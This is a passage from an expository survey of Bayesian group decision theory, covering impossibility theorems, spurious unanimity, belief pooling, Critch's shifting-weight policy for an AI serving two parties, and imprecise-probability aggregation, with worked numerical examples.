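Receiving the best prize contributes 0.2 to the group's total when $E$ happens and 0.8 when it doesn't, the averages of the members' probabilities. The middle prize, $r$, contributes (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4)/2 = 0.065 when $E$ happens and 0.185 when it doesn't. If the group's probability for $E$ is 0.2, then $r$ must be worth 0.065/0.2 = 0.325 to the group when $E$ happens and 0.185/0.8 = 0.231 when it doesn't. The two values differ because Jane considers $E$ three times as likely as Dick does, so her utility for $r$ gets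 three-quarters of the weight when $E$ happens and about 44% when it doesn't.

The group's utility therefore depends on the state, although neither member's utility does. This also violates Hylland and Zeckhauser's first condition, because the group's values now depend on its members' beliefs.

State-dependent utility is often sensible for one person. Mongin gives the standard example of a person whose states include being alive and being dead, and insurance provides many less dramatic ones. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* uses a framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, in which each act, like $f$ and $g$, assigns a lottery to each state. The paradox disappears if one drops the axiom that makes utility state-independent in this framework.

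The drawback is that nobody can say what the group believes. The group would make the same choices if it gave $E$ a probability of 0.5, valued the best prize at 0.4 when $E$ happens and 1.6 when it doesn't, and valued $r$ at 0.13 and 0.37 respectively. Any other probability strictly between 0 and 1 would also work with suitable utilities. Assuming that the best prize is worth the same in both states brings back the probability of 0.2, but the group's choices alone don't justify that assumption. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, found the same trade-off. Dropping the axiom allows a continuum of compromises, but a person's preferences then leave their probabilities and utilities extremely underdetermined.

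Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind had proposed a remedy in 1983, which was to ask people what they would prefer if their probabilities were some stated set of numbers, such as an even chance of $E$. Because those probabilities are known, we can infer from the answers how much each prize is worth to a person in each state. We can then use these utilities and the person's actual preferences to work out their actual probabilities. The method requires that a person's hypothetical and actual preferences agree about each state taken by itself. Mongin worries that people may find it meaningless to be asked what they would prefer with somebody else's probabilities, but he considers the known alternatives no better.

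The difficulty returns under this remedy if the group must also respect unanimity in the hypothetical comparisons. In those comparisons Dick and Jane both imagine an even chance of $E$, so their probabilities agree and Harsanyi's theorem applies. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of theirs with the same weights in both states, and $r$ is worth the same to the group whether or not $E$ happens. But in the group's actual preferences $r$ is worth 0.325 in one state and 0.231 in the other, so its hypothetical and actual preferences must differ in at least one state.

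Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved, for their own version of the method, that two Bayesians again have no compromise in general. They also identified the exact conditions under which one exists, which they describe as very restrictive. Mongin's proof needs even stronger technical assumptions than the original paradox did, so Mongin applies them to only some of the states and gets dictatorship or contradiction only there.

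A family choosing a wedding reception can maximise a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities without stating a probability of rain, as long as it can agree on the weights. The lack of a single group probability is a bigger problem for a scientific panel that has to publish one, because the panel's choices could be consistent with almost any number.

### Preferring a coin toss

Nash's rule also respects unanimity, since raising every member's gain raises the product. It avoids the theorems in a different way, by giving up expected-utility maximisation for the group. Unlike a single Bayesian, a group that follows the rule can strictly prefer a coin toss between two options to either option, as Hennie and Margaret did with the two lawns.

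Once the coin has selected a lawn, a new toss still has a larger Nash product than that lawn, so the parents would toss again if they reapplied the rule. The group must therefore bind itself to the first result. This is a weakness in a rule for groups that meet repeatedly and can reopen their decisions, though it may not matter to a family that has already paid a deposit.

### Several Bayesians who decide in turn

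Kadane, who helped prove the 1989 theorem, later surveyed the wider field in *Several Bayesians* (1993), a review written with Girón and colleagues. The journal lists seven names beside Kadane's, including Dennis Lindley, Peter Fishburn and Robert Winkler. The review covers the merging of opinions, the use of experts, Bayesian game theory and sequential decisions. The last two topics need no group viewpoint, because each person keeps their own probabilities, makes their own choice and treats other people's choices as uncertain.

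Two decades later, Kadane and MacEachern (2014), in *Toward Rational Social Decisions*, judged that attempts to extend Bayesian decision theory to more than one decision-maker had "generally been unsuccessful". They studied Bayesians who choose knowing that others will later make decisions that matter to them, and looked for conditions under which a single Bayesian could be modelled as making the whole sequence of decisions. This is possible in only some of their examples. Where it is possible, ordinary software for minimising expected loss can find the best actions.

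In a drug trial, for example, a doctor designs the trial and a regulator later decides whether to approve the drug. If they have the same probabilities and utilities, the regulator decides as the doctor would have, so the two act like one person deciding in stages. If the regulator is more sceptical, the doctor has to choose a design partly for its effect on the regulator.

Kadane and MacEachern hoped that such cases would also help to explain why Bayesians might want to randomise. Even if the doctor sees no scientific benefit in assigning patients to treatments by lot, doing so is worthwhile if the regulator would ignore the results of a trial in which the doctor had picked who got the drug. Unlike Hennie and Margaret's coin, this lottery is valuable to one person with one set of probabilities and utilities, because it changes what the regulator will do.

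## 2004 to 2026: what later authors gave up to make group choice possible

The impossibility proofs show that a group can't both follow every unanimous preference and be as consistent as a single Bayesian. Most later authors accepted this and asked which part of these requirements was least worth keeping.

### Agreement that rests on opposite beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue against the Pareto conditions with the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not duelling and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so both expect a utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel, and they agree to fight. The men want opposite outcomes and hold opposite beliefs, and the two disagreements cancel out. Mongin had called this "spurious unanimity". Gilboa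 and colleagues argue that the shared preference gives society no reason to endorse the duel, though they don't argue that it should be stopped.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a less violent example, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all want a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of the voters share its view.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto condition only to options whose outcome probabilities all members agree on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group that maximises expected utility meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1, and its utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The two sets of weights can differ, and stronger versions of the condition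 rule out negative weights.

The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem, since the members agree on the odds. For beliefs, the argument starts with an event to which every member gives a probability of one half. The members are all indifferent between a prize if it happens and the same prize if it doesn't, so the group's probability must also be one half. The next step concerns two events $E$ and $F$ that each member considers equally likely, although the members disagree about how likely. If events can be divided finely enough, there is a third event whose probability, for each member and for the group, is halfway between the probability of $E$ and the probability that $F$ does not happen. A member who gives $E$ and $F$ a probability of $p$ gives this event $p/2+(1-p)/2=1/2$, so the group must give it one half too, which means that the group also considers $E$ and $F$ equally likely.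 The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, which leads to a linear pool. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) uses the same half-and-half step to derive a weighted sum of beliefs from a different condition, called restricted sovereignty.

On this view, it is not wrong to follow the averaged viewpoint over the preference Dick and Jane share. Howard Raiffa had said much the same in 1968 about panels of experts. If the experts all preferred one option but their averaged probabilities and utilities favored another, he would trust the averages.

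Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a condition under which more agreements count. A unanimous preference counts if some single belief, whether or not anyone holds it, would make all the members prefer the same option. A founder who thinks a start-up is 90% likely to succeed and an investor who thinks it is 30% likely can pass this test, because both would accept the deal at either figure. Dick and Jane fail it because, given their utilities, Dick prefers $f$ only if the probability of $E$ is below 0.133, and Jane prefers it only if that probability is above 0.267.

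The weak point here is the distinction between a bet and an ordinary trade. Gilboa and colleagues describe two exchanges with the same equations. In one, Alice values an apple as much as two bananas and Bob values a banana as much as two apples, so they swap. In the other, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, and they bet. The same numbers describe tastes in the first case and beliefs in the second, and if utility may depend on the state, choices alone don't reveal which is which. Anyone who puts little trust in beliefs that choices can't reveal therefore has a reason to keep the full Pareto condition. The economist Yves Sprumont did keep it, but as Pivato and Tchouante (2022) note in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, the group then no longer maximises expected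 utility.

Defenders of the weaker conditions reply that tastes cannot be wrong but beliefs can, and that people do argue about probabilities and try to change each other's minds. This is a good reply for a regulator deciding whether to approve a financial product. It is less convincing for a committee that decides only for itself, because a chair needs a better reason to overrule every member than that one of them must be mistaken.

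### Letting influence follow accuracy

A group can instead keep the full Pareto condition and let its members bet. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties, such as companies or states, that might build one AI system to act for both. If they can't agree on how it should behave, they may rush to build competing systems. Before the system starts, the parties choose its policy, which fixes what it will do after every possible series of observations. They have different utilities and beliefs, and each knows the other's beliefs but still disagrees.

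If the system may randomise between policies, every Pareto optimal policy maximises $w_1E_1[U_1]+w_2E_2[U_2]$ for some non-negative weights. Here $E_j$ is an average taken with party $j$'s own probabilities. Each party's expected utility can be divided up according to what the system observes:

$$E_j[U_j]=\sum_o P_j(o)\,E_j[U_j\mid o].$$

What the system does after observing $o$ affects only the terms for $o$. Its best action $a$ at that point therefore maximises

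$$w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1\mid o,a]+w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2\mid o,a].$$

The policy multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave the observation. If the weights start equal and the parties gave the observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the new weights are 0.9 and 0.1. After three such independent observations, the better predictor has a weight of more than 0.998. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

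Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. A robot that always weights them equally cuts the cake in half, which gives each of them 20. With shifting weights, a robot that sees a red cake weights Alice at 0.9 and Bob at 0.1, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and cutting it scores 20. Alice therefore gets the cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Beforehand, each expects 27, which no fixed pair of weights can achieve for both.

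When the parties share a utility function, the rule is a linear pool updated by Bayes' theorem, and its weights shift in the same way. When their utilities differ, whoever predicts well also gets more of what they want. The rule also prevents the change of plan that Nash's rule caused for Savage's Peter and Paul. Once the sampled ballots favor one of them, his weight is so much larger that the group sticks to its plan of betting with the majority.

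In the proof, Critch treats the system as one Bayesian who doesn't know which of Alice and Bob is right about both facts and values. The starting weights are the prior probabilities of these two possibilities. This doesn't contradict the 1989 theorem, because the system's utility depends on which possibility is true. Critch admits that the possibilities are a fiction and that many would call it an error to mix facts and values this way.

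The obvious problem is that if the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would much rather have half. He may not even think he predicted badly, since he had always given red a 10% chance. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, recognise that the gains depend on the parties being willing to uphold the contract once its implicit bets are settled. In the rule's defence, Bob agreed to it, and by his own estimate a guaranteed half would have been worth 7 units less to him. The rule also accounts for how much the parties dislike risk. If half a cake were worth 28 to each of them, the robot would cut it even after the weights had shifted to 0.9 and 0.1.

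A deeper objection is that the cake agreement has the same flaw as the duel. Alice prefers it to an equal split only if the probability of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if it is below one-third, so no shared belief could justify it to both. Anyone who dismisses this kind of unanimity has no reason to accept shifting weights either. The rule seems acceptable for two companies that have other assets and good lawyers. It would be harsh for a country, because citizens with a poor grasp of the facts would gradually lose any claim to have their interests considered.

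The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. Even giving all the weight to one party is Pareto optimal. Critch leaves open how to respect what each party could get without a deal and how to get the parties to report their beliefs and utilities honestly.

### Making the group update as one Bayesian

In Critch's group, evidence changes the balance between the members' values. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) requires a group's values to stay fixed as it learns, as an ordinary Bayesian's do. When all the members learn a fact, the group's new preferences must match those it already had conditional on that fact. The group's preferences must also vary continuously with the members' preferences. A minimal Pareto condition applies only when the members agree on all probabilities, and it requires the group to be indifferent wherever they all are. With three or more states,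 only "linear-geometric" rules meet these requirements. They make the group's utilities a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities a geometric pool of the members' probabilities.

Dietrich shows the difference with a new version of the duel, in which the second gentleman doesn't mind dying (utility 0). The first man wins if he is stronger, and the second wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. The first man assigns these three cases probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second assigns them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Then both learn that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. With equal weights, the group's utility is 0.5 if the first man wins, −2 if the second wins and 0 if they don't fight.

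| How the group merges beliefs | Value of duel before the news | Value before, supposing the news is true | Value after the news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | −0.75 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Geometric pool | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The linear group plans to fight if there is no better weapon but refuses when it learns there is none, while the geometric group does what it planned.

The drawback is that the group can ignore far more of its members' agreements. In the earlier example, two people agree that a pair of states has a 60% chance but disagree about which of the two is likely. The geometric pool gives the pair only 35%, so the group turns down an even-money bet on the pair that both people would take. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition would make the group take the bet. Dietrich considers that condition too strong, because people can agree on a probability for conflicting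 reasons. Their agreement is indirectly spurious if, for example, they all expect Brexit to harm the British economy, but some believe that the government's advisers said so and were right, while others believe that the advisers denied it and were wrong.

This defence works when the members reached the shared number by reasoning from the details they disagree about. But in the example of the 60% chance, the answer also depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. If the group merges the two states into one before pooling, the pool gives 60% instead of 35%. Dietrich replies that an ideal agent would always use the finest possible division, and that real people also revise their probabilities when they notice new distinctions, so linear pooling isn't stable in practice either. That is true of people who notice something new, but it doesn't help in this example, where neither member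 has changed their mind and only the group's description of the problem is different.

Dietrich conjectures that a group can't both update its beliefs as a Bayesian and satisfy the 2004 condition unless one member supplies all its beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante think that both approaches try to settle too much with one theorem. Merging beliefs is a question about knowledge, and weighing people's interests is an ethical question, so there is no reason for the same conditions to settle both.

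Their own Pareto condition applies only to options that depend on events to which people with very different beliefs assign almost the same probability. For example, two forecasters who disagree strongly about tomorrow's temperature will both give a probability of about one half that its sixth decimal digit is even. The condition makes the group's utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities but doesn't restrict the group's beliefs at all. This seems sensible, since no single way of pooling beliefs suits every purpose, but a panel that needs a probability still has to find one by other means.

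### Doing without a complete ranking

All these groups can compare any two options. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish responded to their own theorem by dropping this requirement and representing the group by a set of probability–utility pairs. The group prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every pair in the set. If the set contains just Dick's pair (0.1, 0.1) and Jane's pair (0.3, 0.4), the group prefers $f$ to $g$, as Dick and Jane both do. No pair between theirs can be added to the set, because each would disagree with some preference that Dick and Jane share.

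The philosopher Isaac Levi kept the probabilities and the utilities in two separate sets and allowed every combination, including Dick's probability with Jane's utility and Jane's probability with Dick's utility. Under both of these combinations, $g$ has a higher expected utility than $f$ by 0.025, so Levi's group can't rank $f$ above $g$ even though both members do.

Whether this is a defect depends on whether Dick and Jane's agreement deserves respect. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) discusses a condition, first proposed by Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu, under which an agreement counts only if every member would keep the same preference after adopting any other member's beliefs. Levi's group follows exactly the agreements that pass this test. So the choice between the two kinds of set is another form of the dispute about spurious unanimity.

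Members may also be unsure of their own probabilities. In Truman Bewley's model, a person has a set of plausible distributions and ranks one option at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under all of them. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that, under the full Pareto condition, the group's set must lie inside the set of every member whose utilities it counts, provided that each member cares about some difference between outcomes that leaves the others indifferent. If one member puts the chance of rain between 0.2 and 0.5 and another between 0.4 and 0.7, the group can count both members' utilities by keeping its own range between 0.4 and 0.5. This is much easier than agreeing on one number, but if the members' ranges don't overlap, the group has to leave out at least one member's utilities.

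This escape depends on treating every number in a range as equally plausible. Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025, revised February 2026) lets people consider some distributions more plausible than others. The group can then take everyone's preferences into account only if they all consider the same distribution most plausible. If the first member's best guess for rain is 0.45 and the second's is 0.46, the group can't take both members' preferences into account, even though their ranges overlap.

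Kurata and Nakamura ask what a group should learn from members who decline to judge between two options. They require that if no member considers X at least as good as Y, the group must not do so either. Suppose that two politicians, Ann and Bob, are comparing a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to Ann in state A and −70 in state B, while to Bob it is worth −70 in A and 30 in B. Both consider any probability of A from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible. At 0.8, Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform, so she can't say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob expects the same gain at 0.2, so he can't say it either. The condition therefore forbids the group to judge the status quo at least as good as the reform. Yet the average of their utilities from the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that weights them equally would find the status quo better whatever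 the probability of A.

They prove that the group's utilities must match those of one member unless all the members whose utilities count hold the same single distribution. So spurious unanimity can arise even between people with identical sets of beliefs, because each can rely on a different part of the set.

The remedy is to apply the condition only where the members' tastes agree. Then, whichever distribution is picked from each member's set, the group's set must contain some weighted average of the picks. Suppose the reform is now worth 30 in state A and −70 in state B to both politicians, so it is worth adopting only if A has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3, so neither can endorse the reform. An earlier condition from Danan and colleagues would let the group settle on 0.8 and adopt it anyway. The new condition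 rules this out but allows the group to settle on 0.5. Oddly, members whose ranges don't overlap can therefore leave the group with a single number, but if both politicians had the range 0.2 to 0.8, the group would have to keep all of it. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), a companion paper, studies reserved judgment when the odds are known.

A group that can't rank two options may still have to choose one. Kurata and Nakamura point to methods that complete the ranking by scoring each option with a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities over the group's set. The completed ranking satisfies their condition only in a weaker sense. With the range 0.2 to 0.8 and shared tastes, the reform's expected utility runs from −50 to 10, so the group adopts it only if the highest value gets more than five-sixths of the weight. Ann and Bob agree about the facts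 and the outcomes, but they also have to agree on how cautious to be.
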